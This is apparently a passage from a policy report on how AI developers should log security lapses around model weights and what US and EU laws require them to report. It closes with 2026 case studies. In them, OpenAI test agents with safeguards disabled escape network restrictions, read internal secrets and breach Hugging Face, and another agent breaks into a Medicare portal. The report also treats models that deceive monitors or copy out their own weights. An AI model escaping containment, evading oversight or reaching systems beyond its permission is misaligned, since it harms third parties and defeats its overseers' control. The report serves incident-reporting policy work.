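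The cause determines where staff should look for the same fault. If a company missed a Microsoft update, NERC suggests it may have to check every site with Windows machines. If the fault affects a brand of relay that only one station uses, the company may not need to check its other stations. If a folder template is faulty, staff should check every folder created from it.

The entry should describe this search in enough detail for someone else to judge it. Horton gives "No additional instances found" as an inadequate answer. Her better example states that the company reviewed all 13 devices subject to the same requirement and found no other cases. A reader can then compare 13 with the number of devices the company owns.

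Horton also says that the cause and the fix should "rhyme". If the template gives everyone access, the company needs to change the template, because a training session would leave the default in place. NERC is generally sceptical of training as a fix, because people leave and their replacements have not had it. NERC's *Annual Report on the Find, Fix, Track and Report and Compliance Exception* (2024) suggests that fixes commonly miss the root cause. In it, NERC staff told the regional bodies to make sure that fixes addressed root causes, even though federal reviewers had judged every case in the same sample adequately repaired.

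Someone who did not make the fix should then test it by trying to recreate the fault. For the folder, the tester would try to give all employees access to a file of dummy weights. The entry stays open until a test shows that the fix prevents the fault. If the permanent fix will take months, the entry should describe the temporary protection and give an expected completion date.

### A separate log or a shared one

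A nuclear plant can record security lapses in a stand-alone log or in its corrective action programme. A stand-alone log is easy to lock away and to hand to an inspector, but the engineers who repair equipment work from another list, so they may not see that a broken camera and a string of other electrical faults have the same cause. The corrective action programme puts everything in one place, but far more people can read it, which is why the nuclear rule lets plants split their entries between the two.

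At an AI company, the counterpart of the corrective action programme is the issue tracker, where engineers list faults in their software. If the company splits the entries into open and restricted parts, it should close the restricted part to coding agents as well as to most employees. Agents may have access to the tracker so that they can repair faults, and an agent that can read every entry can also read a list of unrepaired weaknesses in the security around the model weights.

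Most entries are ordinary. The nuclear regulator's examples include an approved worker following a colleague through a barrier without going through the access check, guards missing a patrol, and one of a plant's two alarm stations failing. At an AI company, the equivalents might be an engineer using a colleague's logged-in session, a missed permission review, and a failure in one of two monitoring systems.

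Plants do not have to log events they have already reported by phone, so anyone who wants the full history must combine the log with the reports. AI developers would do better to log every event and mark the ones they have reported. This takes a few minutes per event and lets a reader see whether several minor lapses came before a serious one.

### How power companies log minor violations

Nuclear inspectors read a plant's log when they visit, but power companies send theirs in. A power company that breaks a NERC standard normally files a separate self-report for each violation. Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, encourages companies to file within about three months of discovering the violation. Under NERC's self-logging programme, completed in May 2015, approved companies can instead enter minor violations on a spreadsheet and submit them in batches.

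Under Texas RE's *Self-Logging Process Overview*, any company on NERC's register may apply to self-log, but it must first pass a formal review of its internal controls. The regional body aims to finish this review within 90 days. It looks for evidence that the company can find violations, work out how far they extend, assess their risk and identify their causes. The company must also show that senior managers take part and that it checks whether earlier fixes worked. It must explain how it decides that something was not a violation, including any follow-up of near misses. WECC's *Self-logging Program* (2025) lists companies in the program for the western grid, including Arizona Public Service and the California Independent System Operator.

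Only violations that pose a minimal risk to the grid may go on the spreadsheet. NERC excludes violations involving extended outages, lost power supply, cascading blackouts, contact between power lines and vegetation, or a systemic failure. It also excludes deliberate or grossly negligent ones. A company that is unsure how risky a violation was should ask the regional body or file an ordinary self-report.

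One of NERC's sample entries describes a lapse much like the open folder. A contractor removing material from a substation through a street door went half an hour without the power company escort that the rules required. Nobody was visible at the open door for up to five minutes at a time. The violation still counted as minimal risk, partly because video showed that no outsiders had entered and more doors and walls stood between the street and the computers. Without the video, the company could have said only that it knew of no intruder.

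Companies should enter each violation when they find it and leave it to the regional body to merge similar cases. They submit the spreadsheet at least every three months at first, and the regional body may extend the interval to six. The regional body checks whether it agrees with the company's risk assessment and whether the fix should prevent a repeat. If an entry is unclear or the fix is weak, it can ask for more, handle the case another way, or withdraw the company's right to self-log. A company that knew, or should have known, that it had understated a risk may face formal enforcement.

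If the regional body is satisfied, it closes the case as a "compliance exception", a violation that poses minimal risk, does not warrant a fine and is recorded without enforcement action. NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises NERC, then have 60 days to object. The company must finish the fix within a year of NERC posting the case. The exception normally stays out of the company's compliance history, unless a failed fix later leads to a serious violation.

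NERC has used an older route, "find, fix, track and report", since 2011. It covers both minimal-risk and moderate-risk violations, and most moderate-risk cases now go through it. Under both routes, the authorities can review the facts, someone must track the case for signs of a wider problem, and the company must repair the fault. The company may refuse either route and go through full enforcement instead. By August 2024 the regional bodies had closed 8,627 cases as compliance exceptions and 3,554 through find, fix, track and report.

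The companies seem to assess their own minor violations fairly well. For its 2018 review, FERC sampled 126 self-logged cases and agreed with the risk assessment in 124. In the 2024 review, NERC and FERC staff agreed with the final assessment in all 62 sampled cases, though these came from both routes, not just self-logging. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025) reported that a later review also found no problems.

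These results are weaker evidence about self-assessment than they appear. Only companies with good controls may self-log, and FERC sampled cases after the regional bodies had filtered out wrongly graded entries. NERC acknowledges that a small number of logged violations turned out to pose more than a minimal risk. The samples also contain only what companies logged, so they cannot show how much companies did not record.

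FERC has been reluctant to relax the system further. It rejected several proposals for streamlining minimal-risk cases, and NERC kept the existing self-logging provisions. A regulator of AI developers could start the same way, requiring a separate report for every lapse until an outside reviewer had tested the developer's controls. This would give developers a reason to improve those controls early. Quarterly submission would be fast enough for minor lapses, provided that developers reported serious ones to the regulator within hours or days.

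### Breach logs for health and personal data

Under HIPAA, a US hospital can log a breach that affects fewer than 500 people and report it to the Department of Health and Human Services within 60 days after the end of the calendar year in which it discovered the breach. If it discovers a small breach on 2 January 2026, it has until 1 March 2027 to tell the department. It must notify the affected patients within 60 days of discovery, and the same deadline applies to notifying the department if the breach affects 500 people or more.

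A reporting delay of almost 14 months does limited damage when the patients already know. A lapse involving model weights leaves no patients to notify, and the information is mainly useful to other developers with the same weakness. If they learned of a faulty storage tool a year late, they would have been exposed for that whole year. The HIPAA threshold also transfers poorly, because the theft of a single file can be the worst possible case.

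Article 33(5) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, requires firms to document every personal-data breach, however small. They must record the facts, effects and remedial action in enough detail for the data protection authority to check whether they met their reporting duties. Firms do not routinely submit the log, but the authority can ask for it. Because the log includes breaches the firm chose not to report, the authority can review those decisions. An AI developer's log should likewise include security lapses the company decides not to report, with the reason for each decision.

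Both laws deal with breaches, so a folder that too many people could access but nobody opened would probably appear in neither log. The electricity log would include it if it broke a standard. The nuclear log also covers weaknesses that could have let someone in. That makes it the best template for logging lapses in the security of model weights, because most of the useful warnings come before any weights have left the developer's systems.

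### A complete entry and a poor one

The following invented entry covers the open folder. Its fields combine those in the nuclear rule and NERC's spreadsheet. It gives job titles instead of names, as NERC advises.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | 2026-031, closed 15 June 2026 |
| Asset | One 2 TB checkpoint of an unreleased model. The restricted annex gives its name and location. |
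| Rule | Storage policy, section 4: only people on the approved list may read weights. The list had eight names. |
| Start | 3 March 2026, 18:40, when an engineer created the folder |
| Discovery | 9 March, 10:15. The weekly permission scan raised an alert at 10:02, and the analyst on duty read it 13 minutes later. |
| Compensatory measure | The analyst removed all access at 10:32. The eight approved people got theirs back at 14:00. |
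| Time of entry | 9 March, 15:20 |
| What happened | The engineer copied the checkpoint into a new folder for an overnight test. All 3,000 employees could read it. |
| Evidence of use | Access records cover the whole period without a gap. Two accounts read the file, both on the approved list. The annex holds a copy of the records. |
| Harm | Possible: any employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could have copied the weights. Actual: none found. |
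| Grade | Log only. The duty manager decided this at 16:00 on 9 March, because staff had closed the gap and the records showed no outside reads. |
| Cause | The template for test folders gave all employees read access by default. Nobody had been responsible for it since a reorganisation in 2025. The engineer did not check the setting. |
| Same fault elsewhere | From 10 to 13 March, staff checked all 412 folders that came from the template. Six more were open to everyone. One, which staff found on 10 March, held an older model's weights and had been open since August 2025, but its access records went back only 90 days. The company reported that case on 12 March (entry 2026-034). |
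| Earlier events | Entry 2025-117, from October 2025, had the same cause. The company sent staff a reminder, which did not prevent this event. |
| Fix | 11 March: the template now gives nobody access by default. 20 March: the storage system refuses to open a folder of weights to all staff. 27 March: the permission scan runs every hour. |
| Test of the fix | 12 June: a tester from another team tried 20 times to open a folder of dummy weights to all staff. The system refused every time. |
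| Closed by | The head of internal audit, who took no part in the fix |

A poor entry for the same event might read: "9 March. Wrong permissions on a storage folder due to human error. Fixed same day. No evidence of unauthorised access. Employee reminded of policy. Low risk. Closed."

All of this could be true, and a busy reader would probably move on without noticing what it leaves out. The single date makes a six-day exposure look as if it lasted a few hours, and "a storage folder" omits the fact that the folder held unreleased weights. "No evidence of unauthorised access" would also be true if nobody had checked or no access records existed.

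The words "human error" are the most harmful part of the entry because they direct attention to the engineer and away from the template, so nobody has a reason to search the other 411 folders. Without that search, the older model's weights would have stayed open to the whole company, and the authority would never have received the resulting report. The entry also does not mention October, so a reader cannot know that the reminder to staff repeats the remedy that failed then.

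### Faults that build up in a log

An entry can lack a cause on the first day, but it should have one by the third month. A company can catch these gaps by giving every unfinished field an owner and a due date, and by sending a senior manager a list of overdue fields each month. It also helps to choose from a short list of causes, such as "no preventive control" or "deficient procedure", as Horton does for Texas power companies. Staff can then count how often each cause appears, which is hard when every engineer describes it in different words.

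When a lapse recurs, separate entries that refer to one another preserve both the pattern and the dates. If staff log six open folders in a year as unconnected events, each one looks trivial. Merging the six into one line loses the dates, so the reader cannot see whether the problem became more frequent after the supposed fix. NERC treats repeated violations with substantially the same root cause as a sign of inadequate fixes, and a company can lose the right to self-log because of them.

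Simple date checks can reveal errors. In NERC's own sample entry about the hidden default account, the company discovered the account on 4 December 2016, but the violation ended on 4 August and the company completed its fixes on 1 December. If the discovery date is right, the violation probably lasted five months, not the one month given in the entry. A spreadsheet could flag any entry in which the repair is dated before the discovery.

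Grading an entry late is a minor paperwork fault, but it can cause a developer to miss a legal deadline. Suppose staff found the older model's folder on 10 March, logged it, and left the grade for a monthly meeting on 2 April. Under a three-day reporting rule, the report would be 20 days late by then. The person who makes the entry should therefore give it a provisional grade immediately, and choose the higher one if in doubt. Later changes should appear beside the original grade with a time, a name or job title, and a reason, so that an auditor can see whether somebody downgraded a serious event shortly before the report was due.

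## What AI developers must report by law, to whom and how fast

The three-day deadline in that example comes from the invented scale. Real deadlines for AI developers range from 24 hours to 15 days, and US state AI laws do not require developers to report stolen model weights unless somebody gets hurt.

### Three states, one definition

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on frontier AI in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on the same core template.

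| Law | In force | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
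| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

The information on who receives reports in Illinois comes from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Many of that law's substantive duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so a developer should check each duty's start date.

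All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for urgent cases. In California and New York, developers have that long to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds, but it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities' academic research.

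California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but only large ones face a penalty for failing to. A small company with a very capable model therefore has a duty to report but faces no fine if it doesn't. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The report can be very short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. Unlike the nuclear rules, neither law requires the root cause, the fix or earlier similar events.

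Before New York settled on 72 hours, Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) summarised as 15 days and a report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislators obtained the shorter deadline and the wording about reasonable belief. That wording would matter a great deal when model weights may have been stolen. If an account reads a whole checkpoint at 3 a.m. and nobody can explain it, a California company can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident. In New York, the same facts might start the 72-hour deadline, if the event fits the law's definition of an incident.

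### Why a stolen model may not count

The definition is the weak point. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, the three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. It has to be one of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
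- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model in May, and the company confirms the theft two days later. The company does not have to report the theft to California, because nobody has been hurt. In November, someone uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company now has to report the theft within 15 days of discovering that it led to a death. That deadline starts six months after the company could have warned anyone. The company may never learn of the connection, because the hospital may not know which model the attacker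 used.

The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't help much. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

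California counts intangible property towards the billion-dollar loss, but the theft of a model's weights doesn't qualify, however valuable they are. The developer still has the weights afterwards, a fall in the value of its shares doesn't count, and the loss has to come from something the model did, not from an intruder using a stolen password.

A model that copies its own weights out of the company is more likely to fall within the law. If it hid the transfer or disabled an alert, it may have deceived its developer, and the deception clause requires no injury. The test exception could still apply, and somebody would have to judge whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Even so, a state might, oddly, receive a report about this copying but none about a foreign intelligence service stealing the same file.

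The part of California's SB 53 that protects employees who raise concerns defines a critical safety incident more broadly, so that a weight theft also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. But this definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

A large developer can create a stronger duty for itself. California and New York both require it to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it secures unreleased weights and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and both can fine it for not following that framework. If a company wrote that it would tell the state about any confirmed theft of weights within 72 hours, it would have to do so. Customers and legislators could press for that commitment now, without any change in the law. But the company decides whether to make it, and a company that regrets a strict promise can revise the framework,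 as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that has just lost control of its model weights could keep silent, but it would risk breaking these laws if it kept telling the public that the weights were safe.

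The definition may not change soon in California. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. New York has more room to make changes. Its new office can write rules, and from 2028 the office's annual reports must include any changes to the law that it recommends (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

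### The European duty

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Its incident rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has issued a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

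The Act's definition of a serious incident has the same gap as the American one, though the gap is slightly narrower. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Theft of weights isn't on the list. A regulator could call it serious harm to property, but the company could reply that its property is still on its servers and that no AI system malfunctioned.

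The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills most of this gap for developers that have signed it. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and explains how to meet the Act's duties. Its Commitment 9 sets a deadline for the first report on each kind of incident.

| What happened | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days |
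| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model played a part. A stolen file must be reported sooner than a death, plausibly because the thief can go on using the model, so an early report may still prevent harm. The five days allowed for a theft is long compared with the one hour that nuclear rules allow for reporting stolen material.

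According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a signatory must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action. The signatory must also watch for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. It must keep the documents for at least five years, so the three years suggested earlier for access records is too short for any that support such a report.

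A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to obey Article 55. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 9. A non-signatory must report "without undue delay" rather than within five days, and it must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The Commission has told non-signatories to expect more requests for information. The larger difference is that a non-signatory can argue that the Act's own definition doesn't require it to report a theft that causes no injury, which signatories have promised to report.

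How far that argument would succeed is unclear. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) warns more broadly that future AI incidents may fall outside the duty to report. Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it, so the AI Office could ask a company about a theft it kept quiet, whether or not the company should have reported it.

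The AI Office had no power to enforce these requirements until August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, regulators can also demand documents and interview employees, and the AI Office has hired 38 more people for enforcement.

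These powers let the AI Office question a report it finds lacking in detail. According to Fischer and Presta, it has already opened an investigation after judging one of OpenAI's disclosures insufficient. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. No US state can fine a developer for leaving such details out of its first report.

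Large fines may stay rare for a while. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until the company could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine. Outsiders have limited ways to prompt a case. The AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so the public cannot use it to complain about an unreported theft. Companies that build on a developer's model can complain through a separate channel, and the developer's own staff can send an anonymous tip.

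### General laws that can catch a theft

Four older or broader laws may require a report where the AI laws don't. Whether each applies depends on the company or the stolen files.

A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay. They need not publish technical details that would hamper their response, and the US Attorney General can postpone the disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

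A weight theft might or might not meet that threshold. Gemini Ultra's training cost, for example, is small beside Google's revenue, but damage to a company's reputation and competitive position also counts. A privately held developer has no such duty. The rule is also poorly suited to this purpose because the filing is public, so the thief can read it as soon as it is published.

The 72-hour deadline mentioned at the start comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It doesn't apply until a final rule from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved the target for the final version to May 2026, so developers need to check its current status before writing the deadline into a procedure. The proposed rule covered most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology.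 It counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, so a large AI developer would probably have to report stolen weights even if nobody was injured.

Europe's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity has the fastest deadlines. A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a category, but it does list cloud providers, and a developer that sells access to its models over the internet might count as one, though this is debatable. For cloud providers, the Commission's detailed rules from 2024 treat an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Developers generally guard unreleased weights as trade secrets, so these rules describe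 the theft of a model better than the AI laws do.

Finally, the GDPR applies if the thief obtained personal data. Models can memorise pieces of their training data, and in December 2024 the EU's data protection board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Theft of the weights alone might therefore trigger the duty to report. The case is simpler if the thief also took users' conversations. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline then applies, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

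### A federal bill and an unpublished framework

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would close the gap directly. A developer would have seven days from when it knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred to send the Secretary of Commerce a detailed description, and less time if the event posed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Reportable events would include:

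- unauthorised access to weights, or their theft
- an attempted theft that the developer thinks had a credible chance of success
- evidence that weights have left the company or that someone has materially compromised them
- signs that a model is trying to copy weights out on its own

None of these requires an injury.

The bill also covers near misses. A developer would have to report an event that only luck or an outsider's conduct prevented, if the event was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. The nightly transfer that failed because the disk was full fits this description almost exactly. The open folder probably doesn't, so the bill would separate the two cases much as the invented scale does.

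Initial reports could be incomplete, with supplements to follow as facts emerged. The maximum penalty would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence. But agencies could not use a report to regulate or punish the developer that sent it, except to punish it for breaking the reporting rules.

Congress has not passed the bill, and Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their AI agents broke out of a test and attacked others. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If they do, the Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to decide which developers and models it covers, so the duty could hardly start before the middle of 2027.

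Axios' *Scoop* reported in September 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for overseeing the most powerful models has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that those models cause before release. The administration has not published the text. It showed selected companies a final copy at a meeting in early August but let nobody scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory. Outsiders can't check whether the framework asks for confidential reports of stolen weights. Any reporting duty it does contain would be of little use to staff handling an incident against a deadline, because even their company's lawyers can't look it up.

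On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is voluntary too, so it is no substitute for a duty to report.

### How much harm a law should wait for

Arnold and Llerena argue that the states have set the reporting threshold far too high. If a law covers only events that kill people or cause enormous damage, the government will usually have heard of them already. They also object that a company must work out whether a model deceived it, and whether the episode shows a greater catastrophic risk, before it knows if it has to report. They think reports should give outsiders the facts they need to answer such questions. At the very least, they think developers should report model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed.

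There are also serious reasons to keep the law narrow. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed, with a "very light-touch approach", and a stricter version might also have been vetoed. Narrow definitions can also spare companies arguments about what they must report. DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized the AI Act's definition because so many of its terms are vague or undefined.

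A single theft could require a developer to notify the AI Office, a national cybersecurity authority, a data protection authority, CISA and investors, all in the first week, when the people who know the facts are busy trying to stop the transfer. California and New York have tried to limit this duplication by letting their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, although New York would still want copies of the reports. The exemption might not work as intended in New York, because the seven-day deadline in Moran's bill is more than twice the state's 72 hours. California could accept the bill's deadline, which is stricter than its own 15 days.

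Early reports will sometimes be wrong. On the third day of an incident, a company may not know whether a file left its network, and a mistaken public filing could needlessly alarm customers and move the share price. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, with details once the company has dealt with the event or when officials ask for them. They would allow slower, periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also warn that if only a formal risk assessment triggers a report, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, so the law should set a minimum standard for it.

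The strength of these objections depends on the event. The objection about burden is weak for confirmed thefts of weights, because RAND counted so few irreversible leaks of the most capable models that reporting every one would have produced almost no paperwork. The injury condition therefore saves developers very little work, and it deprives everyone else of a warning. The worry about premature reports is reasonable for an unexplained read at 3 a.m., but a short notice that the company can correct or withdraw would largely address it. The objection about burden is fair for near misses, which could be numerous, so a legislator might well begin by requiring periodic reports of them.

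### One theft under each law

Suppose a company confirms on a Monday that an outsider has copied the weights of its newest model. Tuesday counts as day 1. No injuries are known. The company has revenue above $500 million, its shares trade in New York, and it sells access to the model in Europe.

Because NIS2 may apply, the company should be ready to report within 24 hours. Ideally, it would write one plain account of the facts on the first day and adapt it for each authority. The table lists the deadline for each step.

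| Law | By day 1 | By day 3 | By day 5 | By day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, if the company signed the Code | Nothing | Nothing | First report to the AI Office | Nothing new; the first update is due within four weeks of the report |
| EU AI Act, if it did not sign | No fixed day | No fixed day | No fixed day | Probably late by now, if the theft counts as a serious incident |
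| US securities rule | Nothing | Nothing | Public filing by Friday, if the company judged the theft material on Monday | Nothing new |
| CIRCIA, if a final rule is in force and covers the company | Nothing | Report to CISA | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless important facts emerge |
| NIS2, if it covers the company | Early warning | Fuller notification | Nothing new | Nothing new; the final report is due within a month of the notification |
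| GDPR, if the thief obtained personal data and people's rights are at risk | Nothing | Notice to the data protection authority | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, if Congress passed it as introduced | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Detailed report to the Secretary of Commerce, due on day 7 |

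## How AI developers have reported security lapses so far

Few of the lapses developers have disclosed resemble the theft in that table. In most known cases from 2026, an AI agent reached someone else's computers while its developer was testing or training it. These cases still show how long developers take to notice a security failure and whom they tell first.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its production systems. The company detected and contained the intrusion itself, and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

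The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it anyway and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not suspect its own models at first. According to its technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the breach. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this reply was how OpenAI learned it was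 responsible.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day and the public the day after, so it disclosed the breach about as quickly as it could have once it understood what had happened. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to see that the two companies were investigating the same event. Under the nuclear definitions, OpenAI could not easily claim the breach as self-identified.

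OpenAI's record looks worse when measured from the first warning, around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and use an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI promptly told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July.

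OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Different people at the company had each seen part of the problem, and a shared event log might have helped them connect what they had seen. Under the invented scale for model weights, the company would have to report within hours if an agent got around its network restrictions and into an internal server. A report on 27 June would have given an authority two weeks to ask why the evaluation was still running.

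The details came out in stages. On 28 July OpenAI added seven points to its statement, one of which disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted this with Hugging Face's much fuller account. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff described the message board. The 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement. The public learned only then that the agents had read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

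OpenAI also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done, and the groups published 91 pages. But Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June came earlier, so outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled those warnings.

### The Medicare portal

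In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched back through billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

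OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell the victim. It deserves some credit for the search, because the Australian systems had missed the intrusion and might never have detected it. The delay in telling the victim is harder to defend. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account, but the email it sent was only five paragraphs long. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anyone else could have found the flaw until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September. A short notice in August, with details to follow, would have let the agency do so a month earlier.

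The Australian government was also slow to pass the information on. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low" and told the country's digital intelligence agency on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email. On 18 September, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

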